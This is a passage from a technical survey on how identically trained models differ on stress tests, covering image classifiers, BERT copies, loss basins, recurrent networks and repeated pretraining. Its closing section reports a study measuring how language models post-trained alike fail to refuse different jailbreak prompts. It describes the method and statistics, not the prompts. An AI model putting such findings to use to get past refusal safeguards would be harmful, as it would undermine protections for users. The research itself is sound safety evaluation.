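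The copies also disagreed more often on ObjectNet. Two ResNet-50s gave different labels to 16.0% of the ordinary images and 50.9% of the ObjectNet images. Most of this increase could come from the ObjectNet images being harder, because the models also make about three times as many errors on them, and the disagreement rate is about two thirds of the error rate on both sets.

### Could test noise explain the spread?

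Stress tests are often smaller and harder than ordinary tests, and both properties make scores vary more by chance. For accuracy p on n items, the binomial formula gives a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). That is 0.22 percentage points for 95% accuracy on 10,000 items, and 1.6 points for 50% accuracy on 1,000 items. Scores on the smaller, harder test can therefore spread about seven times as widely even when the models are equally good.

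The result for pixelated images easily passes this check. ImageNet-C applies each corruption to all 50,000 ordinary test images, so at 19.7% accuracy the formula gives 0.18 points, and the observed standard deviation is about 13 times as large. The expected noise is even smaller than the formula gives, because real images differ in difficulty. The result for changed brightness is less clear, because the standard deviation for ResNet-50 is 0.3 points and the formula gives 0.2.

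For ObjectNet, D'Amour and colleagues used a permutation test to check whether the models' accuracies varied more than they would if chance alone decided which models made which errors. The test involves keeping the number of models that miss each image, shuffling which models those are, and recalculating every model's accuracy. After many shuffles, the p-value is the share of shuffles in which the accuracies vary at least as much as the observed ones.

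Suppose two models differ on ten images, and exactly one is right on each. If the same model is right on all ten, randomly shuffling which model was right on each image would give a split this uneven with probability 2/1,024, so p is about 0.002. If the split is six to four, a shuffle would give one at least this uneven about 75% of the time, so the split is no evidence that either model is better.

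Some copies of a model are truly better than others on ObjectNet (p = 0.002 for the 50 ResNet-50s and p < 0.001 for BiT). On ordinary ImageNet, the differences between copies are no larger than chance often produces (p = 0.203 for the ResNet-50s and p = 0.474 for BiT).

A p-value does not give the size of the true difference, but Jordan's noise-corrected estimate does. Jordan applied it to the 1,000 ImageNet classifiers, all copies of a smaller network called ResNet-18, on five kinds of image:

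| Test images | Standard deviation of true accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2, new photographs chosen to match ImageNet | 0.071 |
| ObjectNet | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R, which includes many drawings | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch, only sketches | 0.257 |

ImageNet-V2 is a useful control because it has a fifth as many images as the ordinary test set. Its raw scores vary more, but most of that extra variation disappears after the correction. On sketches, the corrected spread is still more than seven times as large as on ordinary images. Test-set size therefore explains part of the raw spread on small test sets, but not the increase on unfamiliar images.

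The true differences are still small. Two of Jordan's runs typically differ by about 0.3 points on sketches, far less than two BERT copies differ on swapped sentences. Jordan's results and the ImageNet-C and ObjectNet results show only that the runs' average scores vary more. They don't show whether one run tends to misread drawings of animals while another misreads drawings of tools, or whether all the runs struggle with the same drawings to slightly different degrees.

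### Medical images

The test sets in medicine are much smaller, so noise is harder to rule out. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. The copies differed only in their random starting weights for fine-tuning. The stress test used 287 photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data, while the ordinary test used 3,712.

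The researchers measured AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen diseased eye a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. AUC varied more between copies of the model on images from the new camera. Because the test sets differed in size, the researchers estimated the uncertainty in each set's standard deviation of AUC. The two standard deviations differed by 2.47 standard errors, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time (p = 0.007).

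They also compared two of the copies in detail. A given risk score corresponded to about the same rate of disease in both copies for the four familiar types of camera, but not for the new one. A clinic that bought the new camera would therefore get different risk estimates depending on which copy it received. The inputs on which the copies differ can be described by camera type, but the comparison does not identify which features of the new camera's photographs cause the errors.

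The evidence is weaker for a model that identifies skin conditions. D'Amour and colleagues compared the accuracy of ten copies across patients' skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). They then shuffled the skin-type labels among the test images to measure how much accuracy would vary in random groups of the same sizes.

| Skin type | Images | p-value |
|---|---|---|
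| II | 437 | 0.29 |
| III | 2,619 | 0.54 |
| IV | 798 | 0.03 |
| V | 109 | 0.42 |

Only skin type IV has a notably low p-value. With four independent comparisons, the chance of at least one p-value this low is about 11% even if no real difference exists. D'Amour and colleagues call these results exploratory, and the type IV result is best treated as a reason to test that skin type again with more patients.

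Variation between seeds also affects comparisons between different models. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds this variation to a statistical model of how often medical imaging researchers falsely claim that a new method is better. In simulations, researchers needed more evidence to support such a claim when this variation was included.

### Newer tests of robustness and robots

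Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, found an even larger contrast between ordinary scores and a stress test. For each image x, they used a program to try to prove that the model's answer stays the same, f(x′) = f(x), for every image x′ in which no pixel differs from x by more than a limit ε. Certified robustness is the share of images for which the proof succeeds.

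Le and Cao trained ten classifiers of handwritten digits with different seeds and stopped each one when it reached 99.4% accuracy. Across the ten models, the standard deviation was 0.057 points for accuracy and 28.9 points for certified robustness at ε = 0.007. They tested only 100 images per model, but sampling noise could account for at most about 5 points. Models that did well on one half of the images also did well on the other, with a correlation of at least 0.966.

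This number depends heavily on the choice of ε. Average certified robustness fell from 81.6% at ε = 0.006 to 22.3% at ε = 0.008, so a 28.9-point difference corresponds to only about a 14% difference in how much change a model can withstand. The seeds do produce models with different safety margins, but the measure doesn't identify any kind of image on which particular models go wrong, so this is not a named failure type.

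Le and Cao repeated the test with classifiers that look for frost in images of Mars. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.198 points. The standard deviation of certified robustness was 11.8 points at one value of ε and between 4.9 and 6.3 points at the other five. Those five are close to what noise alone could produce with 100 images.

*From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) compared random seeds for several models that control a robot arm. For ACT, one of the models, seeds trained on the same amount of data differed no more than chance would explain. SmolVLA seeds differed by more than that, specifically in whether the arm started moving at all. But their overall success rates also differed, so this is not an example of equal-scoring models failing in different ways. The study also shows how noisy robot tests can be. One trained Diffusion Policy model succeeded in seven of ten attempts,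 then in only two of ten when retested six days later.

### Ordinary accuracy is a poor guide

D'Amour and colleagues found little sign that runs with slightly higher ordinary scores also do better on stress tests, which suggests that developers can't solve the problem by keeping the best-scoring run. For ImageNet-C, every correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on a corruption was compatible with zero. For HANS, the correlation was 0.07. It was higher in a few cases, including about 0.4 for text with spelling errors and 0.47 for BiT on ObjectNet. The BiT figure comes from 30 models and has a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.71.

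The correlations are weak partly because true ordinary accuracy varies so little between runs. In Jordan's 1,000 runs, the standard deviation was 0.118 points for ordinary test scores but only 0.034 for true accuracy. Even if true accuracy perfectly predicted performance on sketches, the noisy test score could have a correlation of only about 0.034/0.118 = 0.29 with that performance. The weak correlations mean that a developer can't use small differences in the ordinary score to find the more robust run, but robustness could still be related to true ordinary accuracy.

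A model's result on one stress test is also a poor predictor of its result on another. D'Amour and colleagues found mostly weak correlations between their language tests, except for some pairs that probe the same behavior. Among Jordan's runs, accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch explained 14% of the variation on ImageNet-R, probably because both contain sketches. For every other pair of image sets, the figure was below 1%. Doing unusually well on sketches therefore doesn't make a run robust in general, and a developer who cares about several kinds of unfamiliar input has to test each one.

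### Why the choice between rules is left to chance

Two rules can give the same answer on almost all the training data and different answers elsewhere. The few training examples where they differ have little influence on the average loss, so a model can learn either rule long before those examples matter.

The two-weight model of birds and cars, with output ps + qb for shape s and background b, shows how this happens. Suppose that shape and background agree in most training pictures, but a share r of the pictures show a bird in a street or a car in a natural setting. The loss is then

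L = (1 − r)(p + q − 1)² + r(p − q − 1)².

Under gradient descent with very small steps, p + q approaches 1 at the rate 4(1 − r), and p − q approaches 1 at the rate 4r. The sum determines whether the model is right on ordinary pictures, and when the shape and background conflict, the model follows one or the other depending on the difference.

If one picture in 1,000 is an exception, the sum converges 999 times as fast as the difference. By the time the sum's distance from 1 has shrunk by a factor of 20,000, the difference has moved only about 1% of the way. A run that started with p − q = −0.1 is then at about −0.09 and still classifies a bird in a street as a car, while a run that started at 0.1 is at about 0.11 and classifies it correctly. The starting weights have determined which rule each model uses, and the two models' ordinary accuracies differ by only 0.1 percentage points.

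In this convex example, the first run would switch to the right rule after about ten times as much training. A large neural network may never switch, because it can memorize the rare exceptions and keep the wrong rule for everything else.

D'Amour and colleagues found this divergence in linear models that predict eye pressure from genes. Some genetic variants nearly always occur together in clusters, so a model can use any one variant from a cluster with little effect on its ordinary accuracy. The researchers built 1,000 models that used different variants and had similar accuracy on British patients. The models' accuracy varied far more on patients from other backgrounds, and their ranking on British patients hardly predicted how accurate they were on these other patients (correlation 0.135).

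Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, tested this idea by training small language models to turn statements into questions. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model can form this question by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary, and every question in the training data fits both rules. The rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". Moving the main clause's auxiliary gives the correct question, "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

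The models also trained on copying statements, which gave them indirect evidence about grammar. Qin and colleagues varied these statements and trained 50 seeds for each version. Every model scored 100% on ordinary questions. When no copied statement had a clause between the subject and its verb, all 50 seeds failed to learn the correct rule. When every copied statement had such a clause, most seeds learned it. When only some statements had one, some runs ended at 100% on the separating questions and others at 0%, while the rest switched back and forth during training even though their accuracy on ordinary questions didn't change.

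So the training data determined how likely a run was to learn the correct rule, and the outcome depended on the seed when neither result was nearly certain. Training was unstable with 5 to 20 different sentence structures in the copied statements, but runs reliably learned the correct rule with at least 50.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, used 80 seeds per setting to test whether larger models solve the problem. Three-layer models mostly scored around 70% on the separating questions because they did not apply either rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, and some scored 0%. The larger models applied a rule more consistently, but they still differed in which one.

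Zhao and colleagues saw a similar split in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 language models. They replaced the final layers of the half-billion-weight model with random weights and trained it further on news articles and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the data, the 80 runs formed two groups on a multiple-choice test. One group scored near 0% because the models did not answer in the required format, while the other scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The training losses did not show this split. When questions made up more than 20% of the data, every run learned the format. A model three times as large learned it reliably at 10%, but its runs split in the same way when the data contained fewer questions.

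When two rules are equally good, however, the choice between them is not always random. In *A Neural Anisotropic View of Underspecification in Deep Learning*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Modas and colleagues (2021) added an extra channel to CIFAR-10 images that was enough on its own to identify the correct class. A simple fully connected network always used this channel. Two convolutional networks, the usual design for images, used it or ignored it depending on the direction in which the signal was encoded. In some cases they relied on the photographs instead, although this was harder and gave lower accuracy. These results are averages over only three seeds, but they suggest that a network's design can favor one rule so strongly that networks trained from different seeds all learn it. Retraining would then produce models that agree with each other and fail in the same way.

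## Do different kinds of failure correspond to different basins?

McCoy and colleagues suspected that their 100 fine-tuned copies of BERT had settled in different minima, but they compared only the copies' answers. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) measured the loss between the same copies. They found two groups that were separated by barriers of higher loss and made different mistakes.

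### Straight lines between copies of BERT

All the copies had learned their task from MultiNLI (MNLI). Juneja and colleagues picked the five copies with the highest accuracy on the HANS pairs where word overlap suggests the wrong answer, and the five with the lowest. They blended the weights of two copies in steps of one tenth and measured the loss of each blend on 512 ordinary MNLI pairs. The loss stayed low when both copies came from the same group but rose when they came from different groups, even though the test contained no HANS sentences. The hidden units were already in corresponding order according to a matching method, so a difference in their order probably doesn't explain the rise.

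The usual barrier compares each blend with the two ends of the line, so it can miss a ridge if the loss first falls. Suppose the losses at five evenly spaced points are 0.50, 0.30, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.50. No blend is worse than the ends, and the barrier is zero. But the loss rises by 0.15 between the second and fourth points. To catch such ridges, Juneja and colleagues defined the convexity gap,

CG(θ₁, θ₂) = max over γ, β from 0 to 1 of B(γθ₁ + (1 − γ)θ₂, βθ₁ + (1 − β)θ₂),

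where B is the barrier between two settings of the weights. In words, take any two points on the line, compute the barrier between them, and keep the largest result. In the example it is 0.15.

They also gave a stricter definition of a basin. A set of models forms an ε-convex basin if every mixture of them, with shares αₖ that add up to 1, satisfies

L(Σ αₖwₖ) ≤ ε + Σ αₖL(wₖ).

No two models in such a basin have a convexity gap above ε. The reverse does not hold, because three models can have low loss along all the lines between them and still surround a region of higher loss.

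Juneja and colleagues calculated the gap for every pair of copies and applied spectral clustering, which looks for groups with small gaps inside and large gaps between them. This produced one cluster of 88 copies and one of 12. They repeated the procedure for two other tasks:

| Task and test | Measure | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, ordinary pairs | Accuracy | 84.4% | 83.9% |
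| MNLI, HANS word-overlap pairs | Accuracy | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| Paraphrase, ordinary questions | F1 | 0.879 | 0.872 |
| Paraphrase, rearranged questions | F1 | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| Grammar, familiar sources | Correlation with correct answers | 0.601 | 0.600 |
| Grammar, unfamiliar sources | Correlation with correct answers | 0.537 | 0.576 |

On another part of HANS, however, the copies that did well tended to belong to the smaller MNLI cluster. This part contains pairs such as "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer celebrated" and "The doctor resigned". The second sentence appears in the first as a complete phrase but does not follow from it. Juneja and colleagues conclude that the larger cluster learned a shortcut based on grammatical phrases, while the smaller one treated a sentence as an unordered collection of words. But a model that relied purely on word overlap would also get the doctor pair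 wrong, so something else must explain the smaller cluster's advantage on these pairs.

In the paraphrase task, 100 copies of BERT judged whether two Quora questions ask the same thing. The stress test rearranges words in ways that can change the meaning. Its score is F1, which combines the share of duplicates a model finds with the share of its "duplicate" answers that are right. Cluster membership predicted this score, but the difference between clusters was only 0.012.

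In the grammar task, the copies judge whether a sentence is acceptable English. For example, "Betsy buttered the toast" is acceptable, but "Betsy buttered at the toast" is not. One of the 48 copies accounted for all the substantial gaps. It did better than all the others on sentences from linguistics papers absent from the training data. This is the closest match in ordinary scores, but one unusual copy is not enough to establish a pattern.

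Longer training did not merge the clusters. Juneja and colleagues compared the paraphrase models at three stages of fine-tuning. Models near the edge of the smaller cluster sometimes drifted toward the larger one, while models near the center of either cluster moved closer to its center.

They also checked whether the weak copies had ended in sharper minima. Sharpness, measured as the largest rise in loss within a tiny distance of the final weights, hardly predicted accuracy on HANS. A copy's position relative to the two cluster centers predicted accuracy much better, with an absolute correlation of 0.65 even when they halved the sample used to measure the gaps. When they used the ordinary barrier instead of the convexity gap, the correlation was 0.49.

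### Other explanations for the clusters

The two MNLI clusters differed in ordinary accuracy by only half a percentage point, but the standard deviation within the larger cluster was just 0.2 points. For the paraphrase models, the ordinary score separated the clusters better than the stress test. Every model in the smaller cluster was at least five standard deviations below the larger cluster's average on ordinary questions, but the best of them was only 0.6 standard deviations below that cluster's average on rearranged ones. Juneja and colleagues accept that rearranged questions may not capture the real difference between those clusters. They also measured ordinary performance on the same data as the convexity gaps, which could make the two look more closely related than they are.

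On MNLI, the phrase test is the best evidence that the clusters differ in kind. Copies that did better on that test tended to have lower ordinary accuracy, so differences in overall quality cannot explain both results.

The distance between the weights predicted HANS accuracy about as well as the convexity gap did. Copies that learn different rules may end up far apart, and the barrier between them may be a by-product of that distance. However, Juneja and colleagues found that distance generally rose more steeply with the gap for pairs within a cluster than for pairs in different clusters, so the gap is not just another measure of distance.

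The clusters also depend on how the model is trained. RoBERTa has the same design as BERT but was pretrained for longer. Its fine-tuned copies had gaps of similar size but no clear clusters, and they did better on the word-overlap pairs. BERT's clusters also mostly disappeared when Juneja and colleagues trained the small classifier on top before the rest of the network, but the distribution of scores on the word-overlap pairs shifted only slightly. Copies can apparently vary in how much they use a shortcut without occupying clearly separate basins.

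The barriers also don't completely enclose the clusters. Juneja and colleagues connected a weak copy to a strong one by a curved path along which ordinary loss was nearly constant, yet many of the models on that path did badly on the word-overlap pairs. A model's weaknesses can therefore change without any rise in its ordinary loss, as in the two-weight model of birds and cars.

Zhang and colleagues saw a related effect between GPT-2 models trained with AdamW and Muon. Along a bent path between them, loss on the kind of text used in training hardly rose, while models partway along predicted other text collections better than expected from the two endpoints. They also proved that a low-loss path does not always exist. In a network with two hidden units and specially chosen data, every path from an AdamW solution to a Muon solution passes through a loss of at least 0.5, although larger networks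 have more paths that could avoid such a barrier.

### The difference lies in the later layers

In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) looked for the depth at which the BERT copies diverge. They took the ten best and ten worst copies on the word-overlap pairs and stitched them together, feeding the output of one copy's early layers into another copy's later layers. They tested all 190 pairs of copies on ordinary MNLI data.

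When the switch came in the first three quarters of the network, accuracy hardly fell for any combination. When it came later, combinations of a strong and a weak copy lost a lot of accuracy, but combinations from the same group still lost almost none. A second method, which compares statistical patterns in two models' hidden layers, separated the groups at the same depth. The copies seem to extract much the same information from a sentence but differ in how their last layers use it.

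This shows the difference without a stress test, but Brown and colleagues had already used HANS to choose the two groups. They did not test whether stitching could sort unlabeled copies. They also compared only copies at the extremes, so the ones in between may not fall into two clear groups.

### Planted clues in images

With real sentences, researchers have to infer a model's rule from its mistakes. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) controlled the available rules by adding to CIFAR-10 images a small box whose position indicated the correct class. They define two models as mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave their losses unchanged. For example, a model that uses only the box is unaffected when the picture behind it changes but fails when the box moves.

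Lubana and colleagues trained one classifier on images with boxes and another on images without them. They could connect the two by a simple curve of low loss, but not by a straight line, even after reordering the hidden units. So models that use different rules can have a loss barrier on the straight line between them. Because these models had different training data, the experiment does not show that a change of seed would produce either the different rules or the barrier.

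Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two models must be mechanistically different if no low-loss straight line connects them, even after allowing for all symmetries of the network. They prove this only for a simplified case. The conjecture is also hard to refute, because a better matching of the two models might remove any remaining barrier between them. Lubana and colleagues do not claim the converse, that mechanistically different models are never connected by such a line, and the two-weight bird model is a counterexample to it.

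Their fine-tuning experiment shows more directly how much models with similar scores can differ. They took classifiers trained on data in which 60% of the images had boxes and fine-tuned them on 2,500 images without boxes. After ordinary fine-tuning with small or medium steps, a model still used the box, and a low-loss straight line connected it to its starting point. Their alternative, connectivity-based fine-tuning, adds two terms to the loss. One raises the loss on the line back to the old model, which pushes the new model across a barrier. The other makes the last hidden layer respond similarly to images with and without the box.

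| Test images | Ordinary fine-tuning, medium steps | Connectivity-based fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7% | 74.1% |
| Box in the correct position | 98.4% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random position | 23.6% | 73.4% |
| Correct box on an unrelated picture | 83.4% | 8.8% |

The two models have nearly the same accuracy on images without boxes, but their accuracies differ by 50 points when the box is in a random position. Both added terms were necessary, so crossing a barrier was not enough to make the model learn the desired rule. The method worked less well on CIFAR-100. When 90% of the original training images contained the clue, the new model still followed it on 46% of unrelated pictures.

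### Shared mistakes within a basin

Models can share a basin and a general rule but still give different answers to individual questions. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf, 2025) measured how often two CIFAR-10 classifiers give the same wrong answer. For one type of network, two models from the same basin gave the same wrong answer on 19.7% of test images, compared with 10.5% for two models with different starting weights. When both models got an image wrong, they chose the same wrong label about 81% of the time if they shared a basin and 56% of the time if they had different starting weights.

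The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the basin. The same-basin models were blends of two trained networks, so they had more in common than separately trained models would. A majority vote among them was 71.2% accurate, compared with 77.5% for models with different starting weights. This gap could come from shared errors or from less accurate individual models.

Hepburn and colleagues also found that a flat loss can be misleading. Some blended models were up to 15% less accurate than the average of the two they came from, even though the measured barrier was small or near zero. In one case, the loss along the line between two models looked flat on test data but had a clear barrier on training data. So whether two models appear to share a basin can depend on the data used to measure the loss.

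*Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) gives a simpler example, comparing two models trained separately with the same fine-tuning recipe but different seeds. Accuracy dipped by at most 0.7 points along the straight line between their weights, yet the two models disagreed on 8.3% of decisions. The model at the midpoint disagreed with one on 4.2% and with the other on 4.7%, so the answers changed gradually along the line while accuracy barely changed.

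### What makes solutions more or less varied

Recurrent neural networks offer a way to study this variation on a larger scale. They process a sequence one step at a time and carry a hidden state forward:

hₜ = tanh(W_h hₜ₋₁ + W_x xₜ + b),

where xₜ is the current input and hₜ₋₁ is the previous state. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 3,400 of them on four tasks, such as remembering the latest signal or comparing two pulses separated by a delay. They stopped training once a network reached a set error, then tested it on sequences twice as long or with twice the delay.

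They use "solution degeneracy" to mean the variation among networks that solve the same task equally well, and they measured it at three levels. For behavior, they used the standard deviation of the loss on the longer sequences. For dynamics, they compared how the hidden states change over time. For weights, they measured the distance between networks after reordering the units to match as closely as possible.

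| Change | Behavior | Dynamics | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | Less varied | Less varied | More varied |
| Stronger feature learning | More varied | Less varied | More varied |
| Larger network | Less varied | Less varied | Less varied |
| Penalties that favor simpler weights | Less varied | Less varied | Less varied |

Harder tasks moved the networks' weights further apart but made their behavior more alike. Distance between solutions was therefore a poor guide to differences in behavior, unlike in the BERT experiment. Feature learning is the extent to which training reshapes a network's internal features instead of reusing the random ones it started with. When it was stronger, the networks worked more alike on the training task but varied more on longer sequences, which Huang and colleagues suspect was due to overfitting. They measured behavior by average loss, which shows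 that some networks perform better than others but not whether they fail on different kinds of sequence. They also did not measure barriers.

In an article for Harvard's Kempner Institute about the study, Huang and Rajan (2026) suggest that researchers who want a common solution use larger networks, penalties on the weights or harder tasks. Researchers who want to imitate the differences between individual animals can use smaller networks.

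How a network solves a task can explain its weaknesses better than its distance from other networks does. In *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2026) studied networks that must reproduce a number after a delay. Some hold the number as steady activity. Others pass it through a chain of activity patterns that amplifies it just before it is needed, which uses less activity overall but makes the output much more sensitive to noise. Both kinds can do the task, but we can predict from their methods which will fail when noise is added. Qian and Pehlevan selected these solutions with different efficiency goals, not different seeds.

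### Basin, rule or run

For BERT, the published averages allow a rough estimate of how much the basin matters. The variance in HANS word-overlap accuracy between the two clusters is 0.12 × 0.88 × (30.1 − 9.6)² ≈ 44 squared percentage points. The variance within them is 0.88 × 11.0² + 0.12 × 3.3² ≈ 108, using standard deviations of 11.0 points for the larger cluster and 3.3 for the smaller. So even in the experiment that gives the strongest evidence for a link, cluster membership accounts for about 29% of the total variance, and the rest is between copies in the same cluster.

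The rule a model has learned predicts its types of failure better than its basin does, because the rule specifies the inputs on which the model will go wrong. Runs can also be grouped by rule even when they are far apart in weight space. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports that networks trained with identical settings fell into a handful of classes with different internal dynamics, and that activity on familiar inputs partly predicted the class. But many models, including most BERT copies, follow a mixture of rules. Knowing the rules also does little to predict which ordinary items a model will miss by chance, and those errors can be reliably identified only by examining each run individually.

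Developers also have to test each run to find out which rule it learned. A barrier between two runs can be a useful sign that they may behave differently, especially when no stress test exists yet. The lack of a barrier is much weaker evidence that they will fail in the same way.

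## Do language models trained alike share the same failures?

Developers train most language models in two stages. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. The resulting base model can continue a text but has not yet learned to act as an assistant. During post-training, developers teach the base model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They usually train it first on example answers, then on pairs of answers in which one is better than the other.

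Most of the language-model experiments in the earlier sections repeated only the fine-tuning, because pretraining is expensive. A few research groups have also repeated the pretraining, which allows comparisons between models trained the same way from the beginning.

### Repeated pretraining of BERT

In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pretrained BERT 25 times with different starting weights and data orders. They fine-tuned each model five times and compared the results item by item. On ordinary MultiNLI pairs, two models from the same pretraining run agreed on 93.6% of answers, and two from separate runs agreed on 90.1%. The gap was wider on the HANS pairs that had exposed BERT's syntactic failures, with 88.3% agreement within a pretraining run and 81.9% between runs.

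The pretraining run also affected how much a model relied on gender stereotypes. Sellam and colleagues used a pronoun task similar to D'Amour and colleagues'. All the models had an accuracy close to 62.6%, but the correlation between a model's gender bias for 60 occupations and the real share of women in them ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. To check whether fine-tuning could explain this, the researchers averaged the five correlations for each pretrained model. The averages had a standard deviation of 0.11, about twice what they would have if the pretraining run made no difference. When they trained 25 classifiers on each of two pretrained models, the correlation averaged 0.37 for one model and 0.57 for the other.

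On ordinary items, pretraining mattered less. Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, pretrained five sizes of BERT ten times each and fine-tuned every model five times. Within each size, the standard deviation of accuracy on MultiNLI was only 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points. They then measured how much of the error on single items came from chance. If a share a of all runs gets an item right, the error rate on that item is

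1 − a = (1 − a)² + a(1 − a).

The last term is the variance between runs, which Zhong and colleagues split into a part from pretraining and a part from fine-tuning. For the largest BERT, the average error of 0.161 was the sum of 0.111 from the first term, 0.007 from pretraining and 0.043 from fine-tuning. As with Jordan's image classifiers, the share of items that exactly one of two separate runs gets right should be twice the total variance, which here is 2 × (0.007 + 0.043) = 10%. The observed share was 10.1%, compared with 8.6% for two models from the same pretraining run.

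Across model sizes and tasks, fine-tuning contributed two to eight times as much variance as pretraining. So a pretraining run can have a large influence on a model's biases even if it has little on which ordinary items the model gets wrong.

### Repeated pretraining of text generators

Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained ten copies of a language model at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Like the models behind current chatbots, and unlike BERT, which fills in missing words, these models generate text one token at a time. The copies differed in their starting weights and in the order of their training text. Copies of the same size generally had similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests, but two of the 410-million-weight copies had sudden spikes in training loss and ended with unusual scores.

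But the copies often chose different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's κ. Like error consistency, it corrects for chance, but it compares the answers themselves. It reached about 0.7 early in training, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there. If two models would agree on 25% of questions by chance, a κ of 0.5 means that they agree on 62.5% (0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75). These small models get many questions wrong, so they can disagree often.

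Their scores on tests of gender bias also varied widely. Van der Wal and colleagues think this reflects unreliable tests, with few or poorly written items, more than real differences in bias. The MultiBERTs result is harder to dismiss this way, because the difference between two pretrained models remained after the researchers repeated the later training many times and accounted for the small number of occupations.

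The largest of these collections has ten models with seven billion weights each. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained them on the same data in the same order, changing only the starting weights. On HellaSwag, a test of 10,042 questions about how a passage continues, the final models averaged 70.08% with a standard deviation of 0.12 points. The binomial formula gives a standard deviation of 0.46 points for a test of this size, so the scores provide no evidence that any model was better than the others. Madaan and colleagues did not compare the models' answers to individual questions.

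### Rare words stay unsettled

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, looked more closely at where the PolyPythias copies differ. Instead of final answers, they compared the probabilities that two copies, p and q, gave to every possible next token s. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(s) log [p(s)/q(s)],

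which is zero when the probabilities are identical. For example, if one model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and the other gives each 0.5, the divergence is about 0.19. Fehlauer and colleagues averaged it over pairs of models and 4,662 positions in a text, and found four phases of training:

1. For about 16 steps, every model gives all tokens nearly the same probability, so the models are alike.
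2. Until about step 256, the models learn how common each token is and become more alike.
3. Until about step 2,000, they begin to use the surrounding text and quickly move apart.
4. After that, the larger models slowly become more alike again, while the smallest hardly do.

In the third phase, the models kept getting better at predicting the text even as they became less like one another. So a falling loss doesn't mean that different runs are approaching the same solution.

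The copies' predictions ended up close together on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of". They differed more on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and on infrequent tokens they were further apart after training than before it. The comparison with untrained models needs care, because those agree only in that none has learned anything. The divergence shows that the seed most affects predictions for rare words, which get little weight in an average over ordinary text. We can't tell from the divergence which model is wrong.

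### Which harmful requests a model fails to refuse

None of these collections contains models trained to refuse harmful requests. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, tested whether two such models have the same weaknesses when they are trained the same way. They started with 75 base models released by other researchers, each with one billion weights. These came from 25 data recipes (ways of selecting and filtering training text), with three pretraining runs per recipe. Chang and colleagues gave every base model the same post-training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models.

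Chang and colleagues then gave each model 3,212 prompts designed to obtain harmful answers and collected 20 responses to each. A separate model, the judge, labeled every response as a refusal or not. A model's failure rate on a prompt is the share of its responses that were not refusals, and its failure profile is the list of these rates. To compare two models, they correlated the models' profiles. A correlation isn't affected by the overall level of the rates, so two profiles can correlate perfectly even if one model fails more often than the other by the same amount on every prompt.

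| What two models have in common | Average correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The pretraining run | 0.984 | 0.982 to 0.985 |
| The data recipe, but not the run | 0.811 | 0.804 to 0.817 |
| Neither | 0.779 | 0.766 to 0.788 |

The order was the same in all 25 data recipes. A separate pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and different data lowered it by only another 0.032.

Chang and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller models trained on one of the data recipes. With 300 million weights, the correlation was 0.981 within a pretraining run and 0.770 between runs. With 150 million weights, the correlations were 0.988 and 0.784. Using different safety examples in post-training also barely changed the gap (0.178, compared with 0.175 for the original examples).

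### Correcting for noise

A failure rate based on 20 responses is imprecise. If a model fails on a prompt half the time, the measured rate has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5/20), or about 11 percentage points. Even for two identical models, the correlation between measured failure rates would therefore be below 1, and part of any measured difference between models could be sampling noise.

To remove this effect, Chang and colleagues split each model's responses to every prompt into two halves and correlated the failure rates from the halves. If this correlation is h, the reliability of the full set of responses is ρ = 2h/(1 + h). The corrected correlation between models A and B is then

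r_corrected = r / √(ρ_A ρ_B).

Among twelve models trained with the same recipe, the uncorrected correlations were 0.930 between models from the same pretraining run and 0.767 between models from different runs. The models' reliabilities ranged from 0.935 to 0.953. Dividing by a typical reliability of 0.945 gives corrected correlations of 0.984 and 0.812. The correction raises both numbers by the same proportion, so it does not create the gap between them.

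### How much do separate runs share?

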